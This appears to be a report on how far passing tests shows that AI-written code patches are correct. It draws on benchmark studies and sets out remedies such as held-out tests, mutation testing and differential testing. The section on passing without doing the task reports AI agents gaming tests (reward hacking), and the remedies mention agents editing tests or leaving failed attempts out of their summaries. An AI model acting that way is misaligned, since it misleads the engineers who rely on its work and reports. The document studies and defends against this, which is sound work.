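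The competition's two highest-scoring systems did better. Atlantis, from Team Atlanta, reached 83.8% accuracy on the patches it submitted, and Buttercup, from the security company Trail of Bits, reached 79.2%. A third team, Shellphish, reached 100%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to strict filtering and partly to which vulnerabilities it happened to patch. Two other teams reached 31.7% and 23.3%, mostly because of bursts of invalid submissions on one or two projects.

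The scoring rules probably affected these rates. A team that was right only half the time on a project lost just 6% of its points there, so it had little reason to hold back doubtful patches. A company shipping patches to paying customers has more reason to hold them back, and could set its system to submit fewer.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with newer models. In February 2026, the team tried ten combinations of agent and model on the same 63 vulnerabilities, using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Codex, and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent had up to three attempts per vulnerability and saw the error output after a failure. Team members then checked the patches by hand. The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities, up from 33 for Claude Code with the 2025 model. But depending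 on the combination, 20% to 40% of the patches that passed every automatic check were still wrong.

The team sorted the 145 wrong patches by cause, with some patches counting under more than one:

- 55 changed the program's normal behaviour. Several agents added a correct check for a missing value but then made the function exit early, skipping work it still had to do.
- 38 treated the symptom. Some enlarged an area of memory to prevent an overflow and left the miscalculation that caused it.
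- 28 added a safeguard that was too weak, such as a size limit that still allowed enormous requests.
- 15 relied on the wrong function or type of data. In a network-analysis program, many agents kept trusting a packet's own statement of its length, which an attacker can set to anything.
- 15 chose the wrong kind of defence, such as allowing certain uses of a dangerous feature that the program should have switched off.
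- 4 divided the reviewers, who couldn't agree on whether the patch was right.

In an account of the competition, Team Atlanta says a patch that stops the proof-of-concept input is only "likely correct". For example, a Java patch could pass that check by catching every error at the program's entry point without fixing the bug.

An August 2026 study by the password-manager company 1Password, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), reports that only 26% of AI patches removed the vulnerability without creating a new security problem or wrongly changing the application. The researchers gave the models a mix of correct and incorrect information about the vulnerabilities, as a hurried bug report might. The 26% is a share of all the patches, including any that tests would have caught, so it isn't comparable with Team Atlanta's figures. According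 to EnGenious' *Your AI Agent Says the Vulnerability Is Fixed* (2026), the study covered 6,080 patches from ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but only six vulnerabilities. A different six could have given a very different average, because 1Password found that performance varied widely between vulnerabilities.

### Repairs to ordinary bugs

Most research on ordinary bugs uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real Python project issues that people have screened for quality. To decide whether an agent has resolved an issue, the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all the developers' tests on 877 patches that had passed this check, drawn from three agents, and 68 of them (7.8%) failed. A company that runs its whole test suite before merging would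 catch such errors without writing any new tests.

Wang and colleagues then looked for errors that the developers' tests had missed. Their tool, PatchDiff, uses a language model to write tests that pass with the agent's patch and fail with the developers' patch, or the reverse. It found that 260 of the 877 patches behaved differently from the developers' patches, including 215 that had passed all the developers' tests.

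One of these patches was for SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics. SymPy's check for imaginary coordinates wrongly rejected ordinary points when a setting called "evaluate" was off. The developers corrected the check, whereas the agent's patch skipped it whenever the setting was off, so SymPy would accept points that did have imaginary coordinates. The patch passed SWE-bench's tests because none of them included such a point.

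A patch that differs from the developers' patch can still be correct, because programmers may handle an unusual input differently when the issue report doesn't mention it. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They couldn't decide about the other 51.

They estimate from the 22 clear errors and the failures on the wider tests that about 11% of passing patches were wrong. If the 51 uncertain patches were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. If the 77 patches were typical of the 260, the true figure could be anywhere between the two. *Decided or Open?* (2026) points out that leaderboards report only the favourable end of such a range, because they count every patch as resolved until somebody shows it is wrong.

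Another project, SWE-ABS, added stronger tests to the same benchmark. Wu and colleagues report that these tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. That figure depends on the new tests not rejecting correct patches. Before the main experiment, they revised or removed new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests accepted only patches that shared quirks of the developers' own.

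Even a fair test can give the wrong verdict if the evaluation software misreads its result, as Qi and colleagues found in 2015. Wu and colleagues describe a 2025 audit that found the same problem in SWE-bench. Correcting the code that reads the benchmark's test logs was enough to change the verdict on 79 patches in the Verified set.

### What maintainers would accept

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of whether project maintainers would accept patches written by AI agents. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The agents used GPT-5 and four Claude models, the latest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

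The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' average score was 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the benchmark's tests, compared with 35 points lower before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

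Maintainers could reject a patch because it failed to solve the problem, broke other code or was poorly written, for instance too long or out of keeping with the project's conventions, so not all the rejected patches malfunctioned. The Decoder, a technology news site, stresses that many rejections were for functional errors, but the mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet maintainers also found more functional errors among its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, more of the rejections were purely for code quality.

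Functional errors matter most when deciding whether to release patches without approval. Untidy code makes later work slower and more error-prone, but it doesn't cause immediate failures such as losing a customer's order. METR's 24-point gap includes both kinds of problem, so it overstates the rate of functional errors.

The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and revises the patch. METR suggests that better instructions or a round of feedback could fix many of the problems. Other conditions favoured the agents, since METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests and removed leftover debugging files beforehand.

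The 68% figure also bears on how reliable human approval is. Maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted. Project standards may have changed since then, and the maintainers reviewed the patches without the automated checks they normally see. But some of the disagreement probably arose because reviewers judge the same patch differently.

### Tests that are too weak or too strict

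Some tests are so weak that deleting a single statement can satisfy them. Krafczyk and Schmid found 59 deletions in Defects4J that pass the tests but are very likely wrong, which amounts to 9.0% of the usable faults. This figure measures the weakness of the tests and doesn't show how often an AI agent would delete a statement to pass them.

Easily satisfied tests inflated the results of at least one older repair tool, jGenProg, a Java version of GenProg. Krafczyk and Schmid re-examined its published results, in which it had passed the tests for 31 of the 259 usable faults. When they excluded 20 faults with easily satisfied tests, 19 successes remained, so more than a third of its apparent repairs had come from those 20 faults.

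Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench with 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken (27.4%), and experienced software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its advice to use the benchmark.

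Many of the broken tasks reject good patches, either because their tests require details that the instructions don't mention, such as a particular way of implementing a feature, or because the instructions point towards the wrong behaviour. Others accept incomplete patches because their tests barely check the requested feature. The engineers chose inadequate checking as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

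Overly strict tests make an agent look worse than it is, but they don't make the patches that pass any safer, so they don't offset weak tests for somebody deciding whether to trust a patch. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, so the model with that score must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents' review found broken. It may have passed them because the tests were weak, because it guessed an unstated requirement, or because it had seen the original fix in training.

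### Why no single error rate applies

These results can't be averaged into a single error rate for test-passing AI patches, because they depend on which vulnerabilities were chosen and how thoroughly the patches had already been tested. About 16% of the patches Atlantis submitted to the AI Cyber Challenge were wrong. On PatchBench, running newer models, 47% of its patches that stopped the original crash failed a fuller check. The rate was higher because PatchBench chose vulnerabilities whose causes lie far from the crash and measured patches that had passed only one check, not because the system had become worse. Atlantis had tested its competition patches in several ways before submitting them.

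The studies also count different things, so an average of their figures would not describe any real group of patches. PatchDiff's 7.8% is a share of patches that had passed a few test files, while its 22 errors out of 77 come from patches that already looked suspicious. METR counts patches that maintainers would reject, including for style, and 1Password counts every patch a model wrote.

Even a perfectly measured rate would apply only to one combination of agent and tests. Suppose a share *c* of an agent's patches are correct, the tests catch a share *s* of the wrong ones, and every correct patch passes. The share of passing patches that are wrong is then

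(1 − *c*)(1 − *s*) / [*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)].

The table shows how widely this can vary.

| Agent's patches that are correct | Wrong among passing patches, if tests catch half the wrong ones | Wrong among passing patches, if tests catch 90% of the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 19% |
| 60% | 25% | 6% |
| 90% | 5% | 1% |

A company can't assume that either share measured on a benchmark will hold for its own code. An agent's success depends on the programming language, the kind of fault and how easy the code is to understand. It may also depend on whether the model saw the code in training, which is likely for a famous open-source library and unlikely for a private billing system. The company's tests may be much better than those in Defects4J, or it may have hardly any. Its mix of work matters too, because correcting a misspelt label is easier than repairing a memory fault whose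 cause is in another part of the program.

Most of these studies didn't apply the same checks to human patches, so they can't show whether AI patches are wrong more often than people's. They show that passing the tests is weak evidence of correctness for the kinds of patch they examined. The newest models they cover are GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, and developers have released stronger ones since. Results on PatchBench and on vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge suggest that newer models will produce a smaller share of wrong patches, but even the best models tested produced many.

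A company can estimate the error rate for its own code by taking a random sample of agent patches that passed its tests and having engineers who know the program examine each one thoroughly. If they find 5 wrong patches in 100, the true rate is probably between about 2% and 11%. The sample should come from the kind of change the company is considering releasing without approval, since the error rate for documentation fixes would not predict the rate for security repairs. It should also include patches that reviewers would have rejected for other reasons, because those would ship too if approval were not required.

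## Why tests lose value when the repair system can see them

An error rate that a company measures on its own patches holds only while the agent keeps using the tests in the same way. If the agent starts running the tests as it works and revising each patch until it passes, more patches will pass, but each pass will be weaker evidence that the patch is correct.

A test that helped to choose a patch is no longer independent evidence for it. Suppose a test lets through one wrong patch in ten. If an agent that has never seen the test writes a single patch and it passes, that is good evidence for the patch, because a wrong one would probably have failed. Now suppose the agent misunderstands the fault, writes 20 wrong patches and runs the test on each to find one to submit. If each patch has an independent one-in-ten chance of passing, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. A pass is then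 likely even though the agent misunderstood the fault.

### How retries change the odds

The share of passing patches that is correct follows from the earlier formula for the share that is wrong. If *c* is again the share of the agent's patches that are correct, and *f* is the chance that a wrong one passes, it is

*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*f*).

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones, and 80% of its attempts are correct on the easy tasks but only 5% on the hard ones. In both groups, a wrong patch passes the tests 10% of the time. With one attempt at each task, 820 patches for easy tasks pass, 20 of them wrong, and 145 patches for hard tasks pass, 95 of them wrong. Overall, 88% of the accepted patches are correct. If the agent instead retries every task until a patch passes, only 66% of the accepted patches are correct.

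| Attempts allowed per task | Patches accepted | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 965 | 850 | 115 | 88% |
| 3 | 1,369 | 1,099 | 270 | 80% |
| 10 | 1,791 | 1,248 | 543 | 70% |
| No limit | 2,000 | 1,320 | 680 | 66% |

The tests are equally strict in every row. With or without retries, 98% of accepted patches for easy tasks are correct, compared with 34% for hard tasks. But the agent completes most easy tasks on the first attempt, so 855 of the 1,035 extra acceptances come from hard tasks.

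Unlimited retries add 470 correct patches and 565 wrong ones. That may be worthwhile if an engineer reads each patch, but not if they all ship automatically. A high number of attempts is also a useful warning sign. In this example, 88% of patches accepted at the first attempt are correct, compared with 69% at the second and 38% at the fourth.

The example assumes that the agent learns nothing between attempts. A real agent usually reads the failure message, from which it can learn about the fault, raising *c*, and about what the test checks, raising *f*. If *f* rose to 30% and *c* stayed the same, only 54% of the patches accepted after unlimited retries would be correct.

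### Searching more and finding less

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, found a similar problem before language models wrote patches. They studied 69 real faults in eight open-source programs using SPR and Prophet, two tools that try a large set of possible edits, most promising first. The usual set of edits included a correct patch for 19 of the faults. Letting the tools change more statements, in more ways, raised that to 24. But the first patch to pass the tests was then correct for fewer faults, falling from 15 to 6 for Prophet and from 11 to 7 for SPR.

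In Prophet's published results with the largest set of edits, a wrong patch passed the tests before the correct one on 11 of the 24 faults, and no patch passed within the 12-hour limit on another seven. With the usual set, a wrong patch passed first on 4 of 19 faults.

In most of the programs, Long and Rinard found hundreds of wrong patches that passed the tests for each correct patch that did. In PHP they found only tens. They attribute the difference to PHP's test suite, which had more than ten times as many tests as any of the others. An AI agent that generates many candidate patches and keeps the first to pass faces the same trade-off, though these ratios don't carry over to it because a language model doesn't work through a list of edits.

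### Refining patches against a generated test

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with two language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on 449 real Python issues from the TDD-Bench Verified benchmark. For each issue, one tool wrote a patch and another wrote a test from the issue report, both using the same model. The researchers then ran held-out tests, whose content and results the repair system could not see while writing the patch. These were mainly the tests the project's developers had written for their own fix.

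When a patch failed the generated test, the model could see the failure output and had up to 15 rounds to revise the patch or the test.

| Model | Passed the generated test at first | Of these, failed held-out tests | Passed after refinement | Of these, failed held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (21.8%) | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33.0%) | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

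Refinement gave each model 22 more passing patches, but 14 of Claude's and 13 of GPT-4o's failed the held-out tests. So about 60% of the newly passing patches were wrong. As in the retry example, this is partly because the tasks left over after a first attempt tend to be harder.

Some patches also fitted the generated test too narrowly. In Django, a framework for building websites, an administration page displayed stored data in the wrong format, and the generated test checked only one example. The refined patch got that example right, but when data couldn't be written in the required format, it showed a blank placeholder instead of the original text, which the developers' test checked for.

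Hiding the test from the model helped little, because a system can use pass-or-fail results to keep trying until it passes. When Ahmed and colleagues told the models only whether the test had passed, 8 of Claude's 14 newly passing patches and 11 of GPT-4o's 16 still failed the held-out tests.

In another experiment, the models could see the developers' own tests for the fix. Of the 223 Claude patches that passed those tests, 13 broke existing behaviour covered by regression tests, as did 22 of the 194 from GPT-4o.

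Both models are old, and newer ones may overfit less. Wu and colleagues also caution that the study examined only one refinement method, so it doesn't show that every kind of test-guided revision makes patches worse. Refinement repaired some issues, though fewer than it seemed to. Eight of Claude's newly passing patches were correct, but one was for an issue that already had a correct patch, and refinement broke correct patches for two other issues, so the net gain was five issues.

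A retry loop also can't improve a wrong patch that passes the visible tests on the first attempt. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (Jha, 2026) examined 488 wrong solutions that three mid-sized open models wrote for small programming tasks. Of these, 212 passed every visible test and failed only hidden ones.

### When one model writes both the patch and the tests

A test needs an input and the correct output, and a model that has misread the requirement may get that output wrong. Suppose the library's fee should start on day 30, but an agent thinks it starts after day 30. The agent may write code that charges nothing on day 30 and a test that expects a fee of $0 that day. The test passes because it contains the same mistake as the code.

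Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how access to the code affects the tests a model writes. They collected faulty programs from five language models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and had the models write tests. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone. Average line coverage was at least 95% for every model in both conditions, so a coverage report would not have revealed the difference.

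Giving a model the description as well as the code was barely better than giving it the code alone. Asking it to reason step by step or check its own tests didn't close the gap either. Both detection rates are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues chose hard-to-detect faults. Still, the models missed three-quarters of them even without seeing the code, so a fresh conversation solves only part of the problem.

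Human programmers share mistakes too, even when they work separately. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Every version passed 200 acceptance tests, most were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of a million test inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently.

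Some of the shared mistakes came from the problem itself. For instance, a program could check whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle they formed, which would be 0 or 180 degrees if they did. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs, since they had used only one small problem.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, testing 48 programs written in three programming languages by several companies' models. Out of a million inputs, 429 caused at least two programs to fail on the same input, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same geometric mistake, using the circle that passes through three points where they needed the smallest circle that contains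 them. Changing the agent or the programming language didn't remove the overlap.

Independent work still has some value. In the same study, a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across twelve models and 224 problems. Voting among three programs gave 43% of the improvement that full independence would have given, and less than 30% when one model wrote all three.

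These experiments compared programs, but a tester must work out the right answers from the same specification as the author and can make mistakes in the same places. As with AI reviewers, shared misunderstandings let more of the author's mistakes through. If this raises *f* from 10% to 60%, the share of accepted patches that are correct falls from 98% to 87% on the easy tasks and from 34% to 8% on the hard ones.

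### Passing without doing the task

Models sometimes satisfy the tests without doing what the user asked. Researchers call this test gaming or reward hacking, and their measurements of it differ widely, partly because they count different things.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks. Visible tests checked each feature separately, and held-out tests checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests. With Claude Code, the pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps, and longer searches did not reliably close them. Much of the gap could be ordinary failure to make features work together, so it doesn't measure how often agents deliberately gamed the tests, although the study treats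 all of it as reward hacking.

*Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an open model for office work, uses a narrower definition of gaming that excludes ordinary errors. The model's developers audited 4,352 agent runs and confirmed gaming in four, or about 0.1%. They had restricted the agents' tools and isolated their workspaces, so the rate could be higher without those precautions. All four cases came from repeated attempts at a single task, which suggests that gaming can be common on a particular task even when the average rate is low.

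The gap can disappear when the model is strong, the programs are small and the specification is precise. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services five times each, and all 15 programs passed the hidden tests.

### Remedies and their limits

Held-out tests restore some of the lost evidence if patches that fail them are discarded rather than retried. After unlimited retries, the earlier example had 1,320 correct patches and 680 wrong ones. Suppose held-out tests catch 90% of those wrong patches and the team discards every patch that fails. That leaves 68 wrong patches, and 95% of the accepted patches are correct. If the team instead sends failures back until a patch passes both sets of tests, the held-out tests become part of the search, and the team accepts 162 wrong patches.

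The 90% is also optimistic if the held-out tests resemble the visible ones. If the held-out tests catch only half of the remaining wrong patches, 340 will pass. Keeping the tests out of the agent's workspace may not be enough, because the model may have been trained on a public repository that contains them.

A team that wants the agent to try again can tell it less about the failure. Sion and April returned the input that caused a failure and the requirement it violated, but not the test's code. This information helps the agent make a repair, but the team then needs a different input to check the result. The team can also have the agent start afresh without mentioning the failure. On 177 of the wrong programs in Jha's study, 10% of fresh attempts succeeded, compared with 4% of attempts to rewrite only the suspect lines. The study used small programs and mid-sized models, so a company should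 compare the two approaches on its own code.

Write protection stops an agent from changing the tests used to judge its patch. It should also cover the scripts that run the tests and the settings that select them. Running the final check in a clean environment after the agent has finished gives further protection. *Occamy-1.0* adds the grading material only then, and *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark that scores patches while agents work, keeps its held-out tests and reference code private throughout.

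Some legitimate repairs require changing a test, such as a test that treats the old fault as correct behaviour. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, where the generated tests could be wrong, 4 of Claude's 22 newly passing results and 6 of GPT-4o's involved changing the test. An agent could propose such a change separately, for someone else to approve. Write protection also doesn't stop an agent from reading a test and fitting the patch to it.

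Separate authorship means that whoever writes the tests has not seen the patch or the conversation that produced it. Sion and April planted 46 faults in their three services to compare testers. The tests that Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote for its own code detected 85% of the faults on average. When the same model worked in a fresh conversation, writing tests from the specification and then adding more after reading the code, its tests detected 95%. With GPT-5.5 as the separate tester, the rate was again 85%. The experiment used only one pair of models, so it can't show whether using a different provider is generally unhelpful or GPT-5.5 was a weaker tester here.

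Separate testers also make mistakes. Fewer than 1% of the fresh tester's tests were wrong, but because one wrong test can block a release, they would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) tested four agents on writing checks from specifications. None produced reliable checks on more than 63% of the tasks, mainly because the agents added requirements that weren't in the specification and copied the behaviour of code they had seen. So when a patch fails a test, somebody has to go back to the requirement to decide which is wrong.

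A cap on attempts limits how many wrong patches pass the tests by chance. In the earlier example, a cap of three leaves 270 wrong patches instead of 680, but also loses 221 correct ones. The cap has to count every candidate the agent runs against the tests, including those it discards before submitting anything. Otherwise, an agent could try 50 versions privately and report one attempt. Tasks that reach the cap are more likely to be hard, so they are good ones to hand to a person.

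To apply any of these rules, a team needs a record of what the system saw. Wu and colleagues recommend recording where each test came from, when it was written, what material its author used, and whether the repair system could see the test, its results or any reference code. The record should also include the number of attempts. The pipeline should write it automatically, since an agent's summary may leave out failed attempts. A reviewer can then distinguish a patch that passed unseen tests on the first attempt from one that passed familiar tests on the fortieth.

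## How to strengthen the checks before relying on them

A team that wants to rely on its tests should first confirm that they all ran and that the pipeline read their results correctly, because a patch's passing record means little if some tests never ran. The team can then measure which faults the tests detect, add checks that work in other ways, and count how many good patches the stronger checks reject. Doing these steps out of order wastes effort. For example, if the pipeline silently skips half the tests, the suite will look weak when measured, and people may spend weeks writing tests they already have.

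### Confirming that the tests ran

A skipped test is easy to miss in a summary. Suppose the tests for a payments module need a database, and the environment for checking an agent's patches doesn't have one. The test software skips them and reports no failures, so the pipeline counts the run as a pass. To prevent this, the pipeline can keep a list of required tests and accept a patch only if each has a recorded pass. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping each test's name, result and log, so that an engineer can tell a skipped test or a misread result from a real pass.

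Results can be wrong even when every test runs. SWE-bench uses a parser to extract test results from the text the tests print, and *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the parser often misread that text. In one Django task, a test printed its name on one line and the comment "Regression for #9362" with its result on the next, so the parser recorded the comment as the test's name. Repairing the parser corrected the test records for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and exposed 79 wrong patches that had counted as passes. Ninety-three software developers had screened those tasks, but they were asked to judge the issue descriptions and the tests, not the parser.

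A team can look for such problems in its own pipeline by submitting patches it knows are wrong. An empty patch should fail the test that reproduces the fault, and a patch that breaks a well-tested function should fail the regression tests. If the pipeline accepts either, the team has found a problem that could also let through a bad patch in real use.

Flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, can block good patches and let faulty ones through. If a suite has 1,000 tests and each fails by chance once in 1,000 runs, 63% of suite runs will contain at least one false failure. Many teams therefore rerun a failed test and accept any pass. But if a patch introduces a timing fault that makes a test fail 30% of the time, allowing up to three attempts gives the patch a 97% chance of getting through.

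Running the suspicious test many times on both the old and the new version is safer. A fault that shows up in one run in ten has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 29 runs. PatchDiff, the tool that compared agents' patches with developers' patches, ran each version 20 times. According to Wu and colleagues, it reported a difference only if one version passed every run and the other failed at least once.

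Security checks need repeated runs too. Zhang and colleagues report that one vulnerability in the AI Cyber Challenge crashed the program only on the second execution. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some competing systems ran it once and discarded inputs that would have triggered the crash if run again. A pipeline that tested a patch for this vulnerability with a single execution would approve the patch even if it did nothing.

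### Measuring what the tests detect

Mutation testing, which plants small faults to see whether the tests notice them, works like this:

1. Run the tests on the unchanged program and confirm that they all pass.
2. Make a copy of the program with one small change, such as a different number, "less than" in place of "more than", or a deleted statement. This copy is a mutant.
3. Run the tests on the mutant. If any test fails, the suite has killed the mutant. If they all pass, the mutant has survived.
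4. Repeat this for many different changes.
5. Divide the number of killed mutants by the number that behave differently from the original. The result is the mutation score.

The late-fee program charges $5 from day 31, although the library's rule says from day 30. The program's tests expect $0 on day 10 and $5 on day 40.

| Change to the program | Fee on day 10 | Fee on day 40 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
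| "More than 30" becomes "less than 30" | $5 | $0 | Killed |
| "More than 30" becomes "30 or more" | $0 | $5 | Survives |
| "More than 30" becomes "more than 31" | $0 | $5 | Survives |
| The fee becomes $6 | $0 | $6 | Killed |
| The starting fee becomes $1 | $1 | $5 | Killed |
| The line that sets the $5 fee disappears | $0 | $0 | Killed |

Coverage is 100%, but the mutation score is 67%, and it would fall to zero if somebody deleted the assertions.

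The surviving mutants are more useful than the score. The "30 or more" mutant differs from the program only on day 30, so its survival shows that no test covers that day. Whoever writes the missing test has to look up the amount the rule sets for day 30, which is $5. That test fails on the original program and passes on the mutant, because this mutant happens to be the correct patch.

Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, survive because they don't change the program's behavior. For example, if the program counts whole days, "31 or more" means the same as "more than 30", so no test can tell them apart. Trying to kill equivalent mutants wastes time, and leaving them in the count makes the score look too low. No general method can identify all of them.

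The other drawback is computing time. Testing 10,000 mutants with a suite that takes ten minutes would take one computer 69 days. A team deciding whether to accept a patch can limit the mutants to the changed lines. Fifty mutants would take about eight hours, and much less if the computer ran only the tests that reach those lines and stopped testing each mutant at the first failure.

Like coverage, mutation testing can't reveal missing code, such as the library's exemption for children.

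### Mutants written by language models

Traditional tools make mutants by applying fixed rules, like the ones in the table. A language model can instead write the sort of mistake a programmer might make. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used this method to strengthen the tests in SWE-bench Verified. In one task, a program had to accept text in any mix of upper and lower case, including the word "NO", which marks missing data. The model's mutant accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it survived because no test tried "No".

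The results suggest that mutants revealed gaps in the tests that coverage did not. Newly generated tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for changed or related lines that no test had run raised this only to 198, while adding tests aimed at surviving mutants raised it to 251. The whole process cost about $2.50 and took 18.5 minutes per task.

However, models produce many equivalent mutants. In one case, a model explained the error it was introducing into a plotting library, but it had only removed a comment. Yu and colleagues had three models vote on whether each mutant was equivalent, and the verdicts agreed with human judgment in 98 of 100 cases. The method also starts from the developers' own fix, which doesn't exist for a new fault. A team could mutate the agent's patch instead, but if the patch is wrong, the expected results would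 still have to come from the requirement.

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a test-writing system that Meta has used on seven of its platforms. ACH plants faults similar to past privacy bugs, keeps the ones that existing tests miss, and writes tests to catch them. Of the 9,095 altered versions of the code, or mutants, that compiled and passed the existing tests, a quarter were trivially identical to the original. By itself, ACH's language-model judge recognised only 47% of equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original, but simple preprocessing raised that to 96%.

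ACH produced 571 tests, and 277 of them added no line coverage, so a team that kept only tests that raise coverage would have discarded them. Engineers at Meta accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed, though they judged only 36% relevant to privacy. The acceptance rate reflects which tests engineers thought were worth keeping and doesn't measure how many real faults the tests will catch.

### Tests written for one change

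ACH's tests guard against faults in future changes. Meta has since tried writing tests for a particular change before it merges, as Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*. A language model reads the change and its description, infers what the author intended and lists ways the change could go wrong. The system turns each risk into a mutant of the old version and writes a test that the old version passes and the mutant fails. It then runs that test on the new version. A failure means the change has altered some behaviour, perhaps by mistake.

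These tests failed on 7.9% of the changes they checked, compared with 1.6% for tests that the ACH method generated without access to the change. Most failures were false alarms. Some came from a broken test runner or a web server that was down, which are problems a team should fix in the first step. Others came from tests that required an irrelevant detail to match, such as the order of items in a list. Filtering the failures with language models and fixed rules reduced the number that people had to review by about 70%.

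The researchers then asked engineers about 41 of the failures. Eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures in service. The other 33 were false alarms, but each took only a few minutes to dismiss, because engineers could read a description of the changed behaviour and say whether they expected it, without reading any test code.

The system examined only changes that another model had already flagged as risky, so its rate of one real bug in five reports would probably be lower on ordinary changes. Becker and colleagues also can't say how many bugs the tests missed. Meta asked its engineers whether they expected the new behaviour. In a pipeline with no people, something else would have to answer that question, and an agent that misunderstood the task might well answer yes.

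### Rules that must hold for every input

An ordinary test checks whether one input produces the expected answer. In property-based testing, a person states a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a tool generates hundreds or thousands of inputs to look for one that breaks the rule. When the tool finds one, it usually tries to simplify that input, so an engineer might see a list of two items instead of 900.

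Checking properties is useful when the right answers are hard to work out but some facts about them are easy to state. We may not know the best route for 40 deliveries, but the route must visit every address once, and adding an address should never shorten the best route. Properties also suit code that converts data in both directions. For example, saving a file and opening it again should give back the same contents.

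A weak property can miss faults. The faulty late-fee program satisfies both "the fee is always $0 or $5" and "the fee never falls as the delay grows". The stronger property "the fee is $5 from day 30 and $0 before" would expose the fault, but only if the tool tries day 30. If the tool picks days at random from 0 to 365, it has a 24% chance of trying day 30 in 100 attempts and a 94% chance in 1,000. A formal proof of the same property would cover every day, but it takes more work.

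The agent that wrote the patch shouldn't also choose the properties, because it may leave out the one its patch violates. A person can often read a page of properties faster than the patch, and the properties remain useful for later patches.

### Comparing the new version with the old one

Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and reports where their outputs differ. If one is the version already in service, nobody has to supply the right answers. For the late-fee program, a team could run both versions on every day from 0 to 365. The correct patch changes only the answer for day 30. A patch that charges from day 20 changes 11 answers, and a reviewer would see at once that it changed too many.

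The comparison can't find a fault that both versions share, such as the missing exemption for children. A patch that does nothing also produces no differences, so the team still needs a test that reproduces the original fault. If a patch is meant to change a lot of behaviour, the list of differences may be too long to help.

PatchDiff and PatchBench avoid some of these problems by comparing a patch with the developers' fix. As Wu and colleagues point out, no such fix exists when a team is repairing a new fault, so those tools' detection rates may not carry over to live work. Comparing patches with a known fix also raises false alarms. In one study of patches to Java programs, this method flagged 16 of 257 patches that researchers had labelled correct. Ten of those labels turned out to be wrong, but the other six were false alarms, some caused by inputs that the program was never supposed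 to accept.

Replaying recorded traffic is differential testing with inputs from real use. A team saves requests from the live system, sends them to the old and new versions in an isolated environment and compares the responses. This can find changes in everyday behaviour that nobody thought to test, and it may show that the new version is slower. If one library return in 200 happens on day 30, a replay of 12,000 returns would include about 60 day-30 returns, and a correct patch would change the fee on exactly those.

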